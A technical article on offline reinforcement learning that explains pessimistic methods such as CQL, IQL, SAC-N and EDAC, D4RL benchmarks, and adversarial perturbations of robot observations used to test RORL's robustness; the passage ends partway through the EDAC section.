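# Conservative smoothing and adversarial state perturbations in offline reinforcement learning

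## Learning from a fixed dataset and the problem of unsupported states

Conservative smoothing is a training technique for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from a fixed collection of recorded experience. *RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for controllers that must keep working when a noisy sensor or a deliberate attack makes their observations slightly wrong.

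A reinforcement learning program usually learns by trial and error, repeatedly acting, observing the result and adjusting its behaviour. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count this process among the biggest obstacles to wider use of the method, since trials cost money in robotics and can injure people in medicine or driving. A hospital would not let a half-trained program treat patients, but it may have years of treatment records. Simulators cannot always replace real trials. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that accurate simulators are hard to build when patients, students or customers are part of the environment. Offline reinforcement learning (called "batch" reinforcement learning in older papers) therefore trains the program only on existing records, and the program acts in the world only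 after training ends.

### States, actions and values

A state s describes the situation at one moment. For a walking robot, it might list the angles and speeds of the joints. An action a is what the controller does next, such as applying a set of motor torques. A policy π is a rule that maps a state to an action or to a probability for each possible action. After each action, the environment returns a reward r, which is a single number, and a next state s′. Together, (s, a, r, s′) is called a transition, and an offline dataset is a large collection of transitions. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the recorded actions, which may be a human, an older controller or a mixture of several.

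The aim is a high return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at about 37% of its full value. The Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. This function is unknown at first, so a neural network, often called the critic, learns to estimate it.

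The critic learns from a consistency condition. The value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next, which gives each recorded transition a training target, the Bellman target:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's action in s′

Suppose a transition carries a reward of 2 and leads to a state s′ in which the policy's action has an estimated value of 100. The target is 2 + 0.99 × 100 = 101. If the current estimate of Q(s, a) is 95, training moves it up towards 101, a step called a backup. Over many passes through the data, backups carry information about reward from later states to earlier ones.

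The policy improves by shifting towards actions with high estimated value. When there are only a few possible actions, an algorithm can compare them all and take the best. It can't do this for continuous actions such as motor torques, so actor-critic methods train a second network, the actor, to output actions to which the critic assigns high values. Both approaches choose the action a′ in the target by maximizing estimated value.

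### Why missing actions receive inflated values

A recorded transition includes the next state s′, but the current policy chooses the next action a′. If the dataset has few or no examples of a′ in s′, the target uses a value that the network has extrapolated from other data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

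Suppose that, in the example above, the action worth 100 is the only one recorded in s′. Another torque that was never tried there has a true value of 40, but the network outputs 160 for it. Maximization selects the untried torque, so the target becomes 2 + 0.99 × 160 = 160.4 instead of the correct 101. The inflated value then enters the targets of every transition that leads into s.

This can happen even when the network's estimates are right on average. For example, two actions might both be worth 50, with each estimate independently 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is then 60 three times out of four and 40 otherwise, which averages 55. Taking the maximum favours estimates with positive errors, and the overestimate grows with more candidates.

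Online training tends to correct this mistake. The policy tries the overrated torque, receives 40, and the new transition lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such errors can even help online learning, because they lead the policy to places it has not yet explored. Offline training collects no new transitions, so the error remains and further backups spread it.

In their experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they trained two agents at the same time with the same actor-critic algorithm on the same transitions. Only one agent's actions generated the data, and the other agent did much worse in every trial. When trained on a million transitions from an expert, an offline agent soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. Even with a large, deliberately varied dataset, the estimates were unstable.

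Collecting more of the same data does not reliably help. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), a standard actor-critic method learned HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, from varying amounts of expert data. Levine and colleagues describe the return as first improving, then falling sharply as training continued. This looks like overfitting, but larger datasets did not generally prevent it. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) show one reason why a large dataset can still have thin coverage, using the example of a machine that wears out and can be replaced at any time. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even years of logs contain almost nothing about what happens to machines that run longer.

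A dataset can lack states as well as actions, but missing states cause trouble after training. During training, a standard algorithm evaluates the critic only at recorded states, so only the action can be unfamiliar. Once the policy is in use, its own choices may lead it to states the dataset never covered. Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with a result about imitation. If a policy is trained on the correct action for every recorded state and errs with probability e on similar states, the best possible guarantee on its number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²e. If the learner can gather fresh data under its own policy, the guarantee improves to He. With 1,000 steps and an error probability of 1 in 10,000, these guarantees are 100 and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring constants. The gap exists because one mistake can carry the policy to an unfamiliar state, where the low error rate no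 longer applies and more mistakes may follow until the run ends.

### Pessimism

The common remedy is pessimism, or conservatism, which means deliberately estimating values low where data are scarce. In the running example, any correction that lowers the untried torque's estimated value from 160 to below 100 returns the policy to the recorded action and the target to 101.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) gives a theoretical case for pessimism. It identifies a source of error it calls spurious correlation, which can arise when the dataset happens to contain a run that earned a large reward by luck rather than through good behaviour. Subtracting a suitable measure of uncertainty from the values provably removes this source of error. The remaining error depends on how well the data cover the path of the best policy, and gaps elsewhere no longer matter. Jiang and Xie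 call this single-policy coverage, a much weaker requirement than coverage of every candidate policy.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL), a pessimistic method that is a standard point of comparison. CQL adds a term to the critic's loss that pushes values down at actions the policy favours and up at actions in the dataset. If that term has enough weight, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value.

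*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates an action outside the dataset. IQL estimates how good a state is from the recorded actions alone, using an expectile, a kind of average that gives extra weight to high values. For two equally frequent actions worth 0 and 100, the mean is 50 and the 0.9 expectile is 90. The state estimate replaces Q(s′, a′) in the target. The final policy imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from IQL that a policy can improve on its data without maximizing over unsupported actions.

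A pessimistic method can miss good actions, and it would pass up the untried torque even if that torque really were worth 160. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, object that earlier methods hold the policy back from unseen actions whether those actions are good or bad. They scale the penalty to the disagreement within an ensemble, a set of critics trained side by side. RORL builds on that approach.

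### The D4RL locomotion tasks

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a public collection of datasets and simulated tasks for comparing algorithms on equal terms. Three of its tasks recur throughout the literature on robustness. Hopper is a single leg that must hop forward, Walker2d is a pair of legs that must walk, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged body that must run. All three move in a vertical plane in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The observation is a list of positions, angles and velocities, with 11 numbers for Hopper and 17 for each of the others, and the actions are joint torques.

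Each task comes with datasets of several grades, named for the policy that produced them:

| Grade | Source of the transitions | Size in the original release |
|---|---|---|
| random | a randomly initialized policy | 1 million |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | everything recorded in training up to the medium level | 200,920 for Hopper, about 101,000 for each of the others |
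| medium-expert | medium and expert data in equal parts | 2 million |
| expert | a fully trained policy | 1 million |

Raw returns differ widely between tasks, so Fu and colleagues put them on a common scale:

normalized score = 100 × (score − random) / (expert − random)

Here "random" is the average return of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random, and "expert" is that of an agent trained online with soft actor-critic (SAC). Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, earned a raw return of 923.5 on the medium Hopper data. The expert's return is 3,234.3, and the published figures imply a random return of about −20. The score is 100 × (923.5 + 20) / (3,234.3 + 20), or 29.0.

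Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100, as when behavior cloning reached 111.9 on the medium-expert Hopper data. Averaging scores over tasks gives every point equal weight, even though a point represents about 33 units of reward on Hopper and about 124 on HalfCheetah.

The same results show extrapolation error on benchmark tasks. SAC can train expert policies when it interacts with the environment, but when run offline without any pessimistic correction, it scored 0.8 on the medium Hopper dataset and −4.3 on the medium HalfCheetah dataset. Imitating the same mediocre data scored 29.0 and 36.1.

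Researchers often tune an algorithm's settings for D4RL by running candidate policies in the simulator, which a truly offline user could not do. Fu and colleagues warn that this makes expected performance look too good. They proposed tuning on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and reporting final results on other robots, including Hopper.

Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, still call D4RL the field's default benchmark, but its datasets depend on simulator software that nobody maintains any more. Their replacement library has new locomotion datasets with experts stronger than D4RL's by a factor of 1.34 on HalfCheetah and 1.49 on Walker2d. Behavior cloning scores 94.5 on its medium Hopper data and 29.0 on D4RL's, so scores from the two collections are not directly comparable.

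### When the observation is wrong

In all of these tests the policy receives the true state, but a real robot has to rely on measurements. Suppose the robot is in a state s that the dataset covers well, but a sensor error makes the policy's input a nearby ŝ. The policy chooses an action for ŝ, and the robot carries it out in s. The dataset may not contain that action in s, which is the situation pessimism was meant to prevent. A low value estimate for the action in s does not prevent this, because the policy's choice depends on ŝ.

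The usual training also does little to constrain outputs at ŝ. CQL applies its penalty only at recorded states, and its loss has no term that encourages similar outputs at neighbouring states. Yang and colleagues tested a CQL policy trained on the medium Walker2d data, shifting each normalized dimension of the observation by at most 0.15 in the direction that changed the policy's output most. Its return dropped markedly even under small shifts. This raises the question of whether offline training can make a policy robust to such errors while keeping value estimates low where the data give no support.

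## State perturbations: what is attacked, how, and how robustness is scored

How much a wrong observation costs depends on how large the error may be and on whether chance or an opponent chooses it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this problem a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary ν and, for each state s, a set B(s) of permitted readings. Each step runs as follows:

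1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The adversary picks a perturbed state ŝ = ν(s) from B(s).
3. The policy receives only ŝ and draws an action a from π(·|ŝ).
4. The reward and the next state follow from s and a.

The perturbed state affects the environment only through the action the agent chooses. For example, a two-metre GPS error does not move a car, but it may cause the planner to steer the car into a wall.

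In most experiments on simulated robots, B(s) is a ball of radius ε in the maximum norm, so every number in the observation may be wrong by up to ε at the same time. Researchers first normalize each number by its standard deviation, so ε limits each sensor's error to the same fraction of its standard deviation. The largest physical error allowed therefore depends on the dataset. If a knee angle has a standard deviation of 0.4 radians in one dataset and 0.2 in another, ε = 0.1 allows an error of up to 0.04 radians in the first and 0.02 in the second.

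The formal analysis assumes an adversary that always returns the same ŝ for the same s. This assumption fits attacks that compute ŝ from the current state and a trained network. Against a fixed policy, the adversary would gain nothing by randomizing.

### A bound on the loss, and the limits of memoryless policies

Let V(s) be the policy's value with true observations and Ṽ(s) its value under the worst adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove that

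max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ C × max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

C = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max |R|

D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The result requires bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. The result is uninformative for a deterministic policy with continuous actions, because two slightly different torques already have distance 1. For such policies, Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the action before measuring the distance.

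The bound is very loose at common settings. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C is 19,802, while the return can't fall by more than 100. If a perturbation shifts the mean of a Gaussian torque by a tenth of its standard deviation, the distance is about 0.04 and the bound is about 790. The bound is informative only when the distance is below roughly 0.005. The theorem is more useful as a reason to keep the action distribution similar across B(s), which is what smoothing penalties do. The converse does not hold, since a large change in the action may reduce the return only slightly.

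A small example from the same paper shows two further results about the search for a best policy. Three states form a ring, and in each state the policy can stay or move to the next. Leaving state 1 gives a reward of 1, as does staying in state 2 or 3. The other actions give 0. With true observations, the best policy leaves state 1 and stays in states 2 and 3, which gives every state a value of 100 at γ = 0.99.

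Now let the adversary present any state as any other. It shows state 1 as state 2, so the policy stays when it should move, and it shows states 2 and 3 as state 1, so the policy moves when it should stay. The values under the worst adversary are:

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for true observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay or move at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
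| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

The remaining deterministic policies also earn 0, so from state 1, acting at random beats every deterministic policy. By contrast, an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any random one.

The example also has no memoryless policy that is best from every state. Always staying earns 100 from state 2 but nothing from state 1, and no other memoryless policy earns 100 from state 2. One can still rank policies by their average return over starting states, but the ranking depends on how often each starting state occurs.

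Memory can help an agent withstand perturbed observations. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) show that once the adversary is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which past observations carry information about the current state. They tested this on a small grid with a goal and several traps, where the adversary could report any neighbouring cell as the agent's position. A policy that was optimal for true observations repeatedly ran into a trap, while a controller with eight memory states, computed for the same adversary, earned a nearly perfect reward.

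The first policy in that test was an exact table, so its failure did not come from a neural network's sensitivity to small input changes, and a smoother network would not have fixed it. RORL's policy also cannot use the history, because it is a feedforward network that reads only the current observation.

### Four kinds of disturbance

Work on "robust" reinforcement learning covers several different problems. One is state perturbation, which changes only the state the policy observes. Suppose a two-legged walking robot's left knee is at 28° but the sensor reports 30°. The policy chooses a torque for a knee at 30°, the motor delivers exactly that torque, and the leg swings from its true angle of 28° under the usual physics.

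When the dynamics change, the sensor's reading of 28° is correct, but the lower leg is heavier than it was when the data were collected, so the torque that used to work swings the leg too little. The worst-case model for this problem is the robust Markov decision process, in which the environment may follow any transition probabilities from a given set. Much of the literature uses "robust reinforcement learning" in this sense.

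When actions are disturbed, the sensor reading is correct and the leg has its usual weight, but a worn motor delivers a torque of 0.4 when the policy outputs 0.5.

When training data is corrupted, an attacker has altered the records before training, and everything works normally when the policy is used. The attacker might have raised the reward wherever the robot locked its knee, so that the policy learned to walk stiff-legged. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) note in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that tampering with rewards matters only during training, because a finished policy doesn't use rewards to choose its actions.

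Within a single step, misreading the knee angle has the same effect as some disturbance to the action, because the error reaches the leg only as a different torque. The attacker, however, can choose only among the torques the policy would output for nearby readings. If the policy outputs the same torque for every reading between 26° and 30°, a sensor error within that range does no harm, but a worn motor still delivers too little torque. Robustness to one kind of disturbance is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another.

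An agent that trains against a fixed opponent who pushes the robot still observes the true state and faces an ordinary Markov decision process. If the opponent alters the sensor readings instead, the agent faces a partially observable problem, which is harder.

### The attacks in the RORL experiments

Yang and colleagues tested RORL and its competitors with three attacks, each of which picks a new ŝ from the ball of radius ε at every step. The simplest draws ŝ uniformly at random, which simulates ordinary sensor noise.

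The action-difference attack looks for the reading that changes the policy's output most:

ŝ = argmax D_J(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), where D_J(P, Q) = ½ [KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single Gaussian torque with a fixed standard deviation, D_J is half the squared shift in the mean, with the shift measured in standard deviations. A shift of 0.3 gives a D_J of 4.5 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but 0.5 if it is 0.3. Zhang and colleagues proposed this attack in 2020 as the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, using a one-sided KL divergence. The attack follows from their bound and requires no critic.

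The min-Q attack looks for the reading that leads to the worst action according to a critic:

ŝ = argmin Q(s, π(ŝ))

For methods with several critics, Yang and colleagues average the critics' estimates. The first argument of Q is the true state because the robot will act from that state. An earlier version of the attack used the perturbed state both as this argument and as the policy's input, which evaluates the action as if the false reading were true. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected version more successful.

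Neither optimization can be solved exactly for a neural network, so Yang and colleagues run each attack with two kinds of search. The first, which takes less computation, draws 50 points uniformly from the ball and keeps the best. The second, which they call "mixed order", draws 20 starting points and improves each with 10 gradient steps of size ε/10, clipping the result back into the ball after every step. Random starts are necessary for the action-difference attack because the difference and its gradient are both zero at ŝ = s, so a gradient search started at the true state would never move.

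Fifty random samples cover a high-dimensional ball poorly. Suppose a policy's output depends linearly and equally on all 17 numbers in the Walker2d observation. The output then changes most when every number is off by the full ε in the right direction. The best of 50 random points typically produces only about a third of that change, because most of its errors are smaller than ε and some cancel others.

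In the experiments, the robustness score depended heavily on how the attack searched for a perturbation. On the medium Walker2d data, RORL's average score under the action-difference attack was 91.0 when the attack searched by sampling and 56.9 when it used gradient steps, with the same objective and radii.

Every attacker must read the true state in real time and overwrite the observation. The further requirements differ:

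| Attack | Search | What else the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | one uniform draw | the scale of each sensor |
| Action difference | 50 samples | the policy's output for any chosen input |
| Action difference, mixed order | 20 starts, 10 gradient steps | the policy's gradients |
| Min-Q | 50 samples | the outputs of the policy and the critic |
| Min-Q, mixed order | 20 starts, 10 gradient steps | the gradients of both |

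Access to the critic is a strong assumption, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because a robot needs only its policy to operate. It also makes methods harder to compare. If a critic is inaccurate or changes erratically, an attacker relying on it can choose harmless perturbations, which makes the policy look more robust than it is.

Yang and colleagues swapped critics between RORL and EDAC, the ensemble method of An and colleagues. At the largest sampled min-Q attack on the medium Walker2d data, RORL led by 37.3 points when the attacker used each method's own critics, and by 51.2 points when the attacker used the same critics against both. The original comparison therefore understated RORL's advantage, because EDAC's critics guided the attack poorly.

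The attacker can instead train a new critic for the attack. The robust Sarsa attack of Zhang and colleagues runs the finished policy and learns its action values from the resulting transitions, while penalizing sharp changes in those values between similar actions. The new critic then guides a min-Q search. This attack doesn't need the defender's critic, but the attacker must first collect experience with the policy.

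### Adversaries trained over whole episodes

All of these attacks optimize the perturbation one step at a time, but the damage accumulates over an episode. The action-difference attack does not account for the action's consequences, so it may produce a very different torque that is harmless.

The min-Q attack does consider the future, but usually the wrong one. An ordinary critic estimates the return when the policy receives true observations from the next step onwards, whereas the attacker will go on falsifying them. For a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case value satisfies

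Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[r + γ Ṽ(s′)], with a drawn from π(·|ŝ)

The right-hand side contains Ṽ(s′), the value under continued attack. A min-Q attack in effect replaces it with the ordinary value V(s′).

Suppose, for example, that one false reading makes the walking robot take a short step, which gives a return of 95 if all later readings are true. A different false reading makes it place its feet too close together, which gives 99 on the same assumption. The min-Q attacker chooses the short step because 95 is the lower return. But a robot with its feet close together may fall at the next false reading, which would reduce the return to 40. If the short step creates no such weakness, the attacker would do much better to choose the other reading.

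An adversary can learn such sequences by reinforcement learning. Once the robot's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker observes the true state, chooses a perturbation as its action, and receives the negative of the robot's reward. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, and its optimal policy is the strongest possible adversary. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network as the attacker using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an online algorithm, and projected each perturbation back into the permitted ball.

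The attacker can train the adversary without gradients from the victim's policy, but needs many episodes with that policy and a record of the rewards, and must repeat the training for every new policy. The trained network only approximates the optimal adversary, so a stronger attack may exist.

The 2021 experiments compared the attacks on undefended agents that had themselves learned online with PPO. The average raw returns over 50 episodes were:

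| Robot and radius | No attack | Random noise | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

Under the robust Sarsa attack, HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot, more or less stopped moving. The learned adversary made them run backwards, which explains the negative returns.

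The gap between attacks can be even more misleading for a defended agent. An Ant policy trained with a smoothing penalty had a return of 4,292 without an attack and 4,662 under the action-difference attack, which alone would have suggested complete robustness. The learned adversary reduced the return to 2,511.

Nakanishi and colleagues illustrate the weakness of local tests with a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, and the wide one is safer in fog. The traveller makes the important decision well before reaching either bridge, and measuring how much each action changes under a small error cannot show which route is safer.

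A policy's return under any particular attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case return. Yang and colleagues did not test RORL against a learned adversary, so its published scores may overstate its performance against the strongest adversary within the same radius.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work abandons the ε-ball. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that observe camera images. Small changes to individual pixels can cause a network to make errors but rarely alter what the image shows. In the paper's driving example, a conventional attack with a budget of 15/255 per pixel adds visible noise but leaves every pedestrian in place, so a defence that removes noise can recover the scene.

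The SHIFT attack generates a new image with a diffusion model, a network that produces realistic images by removing noise step by step. The model learns from undisturbed runs of the environment and takes the recent history as input, so that the false image fits what came before. At each step, the attack uses the victim's policy and value function to steer generation towards images that lead to bad actions, and a separate network to steer it away from unrealistic ones.

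SHIFT has two versions. One follows the true history and might, for example, delete a pedestrian from the crossing ahead of a car. The other builds a consistent imaginary history, in which the car might already have passed the crossing. Sun and colleagues report that SHIFT defeated every defence they tested and cut returns by more than half in various environments. The attacker needs extensive access, including to the true state in real time, the policy, any defences and a clean copy of the environment. However, the attacker can target a new policy without retraining the diffusion model.

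The objection to pixel noise applies less to the D4RL robots, whose observations are short lists of positions, angles and velocities. Changing a knee angle directly changes what the observation means. The concern about history still applies, because an attack that chooses each ŝ separately can make a reading jump by up to 2ε between steps even if the knee is still. A simple check against recent readings might detect that jump.

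*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. If a policy trains against an attack that is too strong, the task can become impossible, and the policy then learns nothing from the attack. In the paper's example, large errors may be harmless in an open field but make a narrow bridge impossible to cross.

Their solution is to limit the damage instead of the size of the error. Let Q_clean be the best achievable value without an attack and Q_worst the best achievable value under the strongest permitted attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it can still achieve at least

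Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst)

at every state and action. With values of 100 and 20 and α = 0.6, for example, a return of 68 must remain possible. In practice nobody knows these optimal values, so Schott and colleagues train a critic that estimates the return for each size of perturbation. At each state they then find the largest of 40 candidate sizes that meets the condition for a slowly updated copy of the current policy. They draw the actual size at random from an exponential distribution, which favours small perturbations and exceeds that limit only with a small, preset probability.

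The HalfCheetah experiment continued training an existing SAC agent in the simulator, so it was not offline. Policies trained against one fixed perturbation size did well at that size and poorly at much smaller or larger ones. Training with random sizes gave broader robustness. Training against the adaptive attack with α = 0.6 did better than both at every perturbation size tested, and it preserved more of the return without an attack than training with random sizes did. The poor results of the fixed-size policies at other sizes are a good reason to test any defence at several sizes.

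### Robust scores

Yang and colleagues evaluate each policy at a series of increasing radii between 0 and 0.3. At each radius they run 10 episodes of 1,000 steps for each of four training seeds and convert the average return to a D4RL normalized score. Earlier papers usually compared the resulting curves by eye. To compare them numerically, Yang and colleagues define two summaries. If R₁, …, R_M are the scores at M radii in increasing order, then

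robust score = (1/M) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_M)

weighted robust score = 2/[M(M + 1)] × (1·R₁ + 2·R₂ + … + M·R_M)

The robust score is proportional to the area under the curve if the radii are evenly spaced. The weighted version counts larger perturbations more, with weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% when there are four radii.

Consider three invented policies:

| Policy | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | Robust score | Weighted score |
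|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 60 | 47 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 44 |

For policy A, the weighted score is 0.1 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 47. All three policies have the same robust score, but they suit different uses. If the real sensor error never exceeds 0.1, policy C is the best and B the worst. If errors of 0.3 are common, B is the only acceptable choice. B has the highest weighted score, but it would be the wrong recommendation for the accurate sensor.

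The result also depends on the largest radius tested. Without the column for ε = 0.3, the robust scores would be 76.7 for A, 60 for B and 73.3 for C, so a published robust score means little without the range of radii tested.

The choice of summary score can also change how real methods rank. Under random noise on the medium HalfCheetah data, EDAC has a slightly higher robust score than RORL (59.2 to 58.6) but a slightly lower weighted score (57.0 to 57.4).

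A poor policy can also have a flat curve. On the medium Hopper data, a ten-critic version of SAC could hardly hop even without perturbations, with a clean score of 0.8. The mixed-order min-Q attack therefore did no measurable damage, and the agent's robust score was 1.36 under this attack and 0.79 under random noise.

Averaging scores over attacks hides how differently a policy performs under random noise and against an opponent. RORL's overall score of 71.2 on the medium Walker2d data is the mean of five robust scores, ranging from 94.1 under random noise to 43.3 under the mixed-order min-Q attack. The random-noise score is more relevant to a noisy sensor, but an opponent with full access would choose the min-Q attack.

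In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used a stricter convention, reporting the lowest return over all their attacks, including hundreds of separately trained adversaries. To limit the influence of lucky training runs, they trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness. But their tables cover only one radius per robot, so they do not show how quickly performance declines as the error grows.

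Even a score for one attack at one radius is an average over episodes. In the same experiments, a Hopper policy trained with a smoothing penalty had a mean return of 1,076 against the learned adversary, with a standard deviation of 791 across 50 episodes. For a robot that must not fall, the share of episodes that end in a fall would be more informative than the mean return.

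## Pessimism from disagreement among value functions: SAC-N, EDAC and PBRL

RORL takes its critics' training target from SAC-N and its penalty on unfamiliar actions from PBRL. EDAC, RORL's main competitor in the attack experiments, refines SAC-N. All three older methods train N critics in parallel on the same dataset and lower the value of an action when the critics disagree about it.

The critics share an architecture and at first differ only in their random initial weights. Training pulls their estimates together at recorded state-action pairs, because every critic fits the same data there. Where data are scarce, each estimate still depends on the critic's initial weights and on how it extrapolates, so the estimates spread out. The spread serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment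 that more data would not remove.

### SAC-N: the lowest of N estimates

Ordinary soft actor-critic already trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, a precaution against overestimation in online learning. An and colleagues raised the number from 2 to N and changed nothing else. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of transitions (s, a, r, s′) from the dataset.
2. For each transition, draw an action a′ from the current policy at s′.
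3. Evaluate (s′, a′) with slowly updated copies of all N critics, written Q̄₁, …, Q̄_N, and keep the lowest value.
4. Compute the target y = r + γ [min over j of Q̄_j(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)].
5. Move every critic's estimate of Q(s, a) towards this one number y.
6. Adjust the policy to increase min over j of Q_j(s, a) − α log π(a|s), for actions a drawn from the policy at the recorded states.

The term −α log π is SAC's entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its action distribution broad. All the pessimism comes from the two minimum operations.

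Taking a minimum has nearly the same effect as subtracting a multiple of the critics' standard deviation. If the N estimates are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, then An and colleagues approximate the expected minimum as

E[min] ≈ m − Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1)) × σ

Here π is the number 3.14159…, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. The multiplier depends only on N. The table below applies it to the earlier example, in which a recorded torque was worth 100 and an untried one had an inflated estimate of 160. The assumed standard deviation of the critics' estimates is 2 for the recorded torque and 50 for the untried one.

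| N | Penalty in standard deviations | Recorded torque | Untried torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 99 | 130 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 97 | 82 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 95 | 47 |
| 500 | 3.03 | 94 | 8 |

With two critics, the untried torque still looks better, so ordinary SAC wrongly chooses it. With ten, the policy returns to the recorded torque and the target becomes about 98, slightly below the correct 101. Adding more critics increases the penalty slowly, and going from ten to 500 only about doubles it.

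If the ten critics' estimates for the untried torque had a standard deviation of just 5, its value would fall only to 152 and the policy would choose it. CQL's penalty does not depend on this spread. An and colleagues found that, on the medium datasets, SAC-N and EDAC chose actions across a wider range of distances from the recorded actions than CQL did.

They also checked that taking the minimum penalizes actions outside the dataset more than those in it. While training ten critics on the medium HalfCheetah data, they measured the gap between the average estimate and the lowest one. Throughout training, the gap was much larger for uniformly random actions than for recorded ones, and this difference grew with N.

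### EDAC: making the critics' slopes differ

SAC-N sometimes needs a very large ensemble. It used 500 critics on the medium Hopper data, which helps explain why the ten-critic version tested by Yang and colleagues performed poorly on Hopper. An and colleagues traced the problem to the critics' action gradients. The gradient ∇ₐQ_j(s, a) is a vector of how fast critic j's estimate rises as each torque increases. SAC-N performed worse on this dataset when the critics' gradients pointed in similar directions.

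Suppose a robot's action consists of two torques, and two critics give the same value for a recorded action. Their gradients there are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). If the policy increases the second torque by a small amount k, one estimate rises by 0.6k and the other falls by 0.6k, so the minimum falls. If the policy increases the first torque by k instead, both estimates rise by 0.8k. This new action is just as far from the recorded one, but the minimum rises, so the policy will move in that direction.

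More generally, let w be a direction of length 1 in the space of actions, and let V be the covariance matrix of the gradients across the critics. If the critics agree at the recorded action a and are roughly linear around it, then

variance of Q_j(s, a + kw) across critics ≈ k² wᵀVw

An and colleagues normalize the gradients to length 1 and bound this variance in the direction where it is smallest. If the smallest cosine similarity between any two gradients is 1 − δ, and actions have d dimensions, the variance in that direction is at most k²δ(N − 1)/(Nd). With d = 3, N = 50 and δ = 0.03, the standard deviation is at most about 0.1k, and taking the minimum over the critics subtracts about 0.22k. If the critics all predict a gain of nearly k in that direction, the penalty removes less than a quarter of it. With 500 critics it would still remove only about 0.30k, so adding critics is an inefficient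 way to increase the penalty.

EDAC, short for ensemble-diversified actor-critic, changes the gradients instead. Ideally it would maximize the variance in the least penalized direction, which is the smallest eigenvalue of V, but that is expensive to optimize. It maximizes the total variance over all directions, which for gradients of length 1 equals 1 minus the squared length of the average gradient. In practice this means adding the following term, with weight η, to the critics' loss:

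diversity term = average over recorded (s, a) of 1/(N − 1) × Σ over i ≠ j of cos(∇ₐQ_i(s, a), ∇ₐQ_j(s, a))

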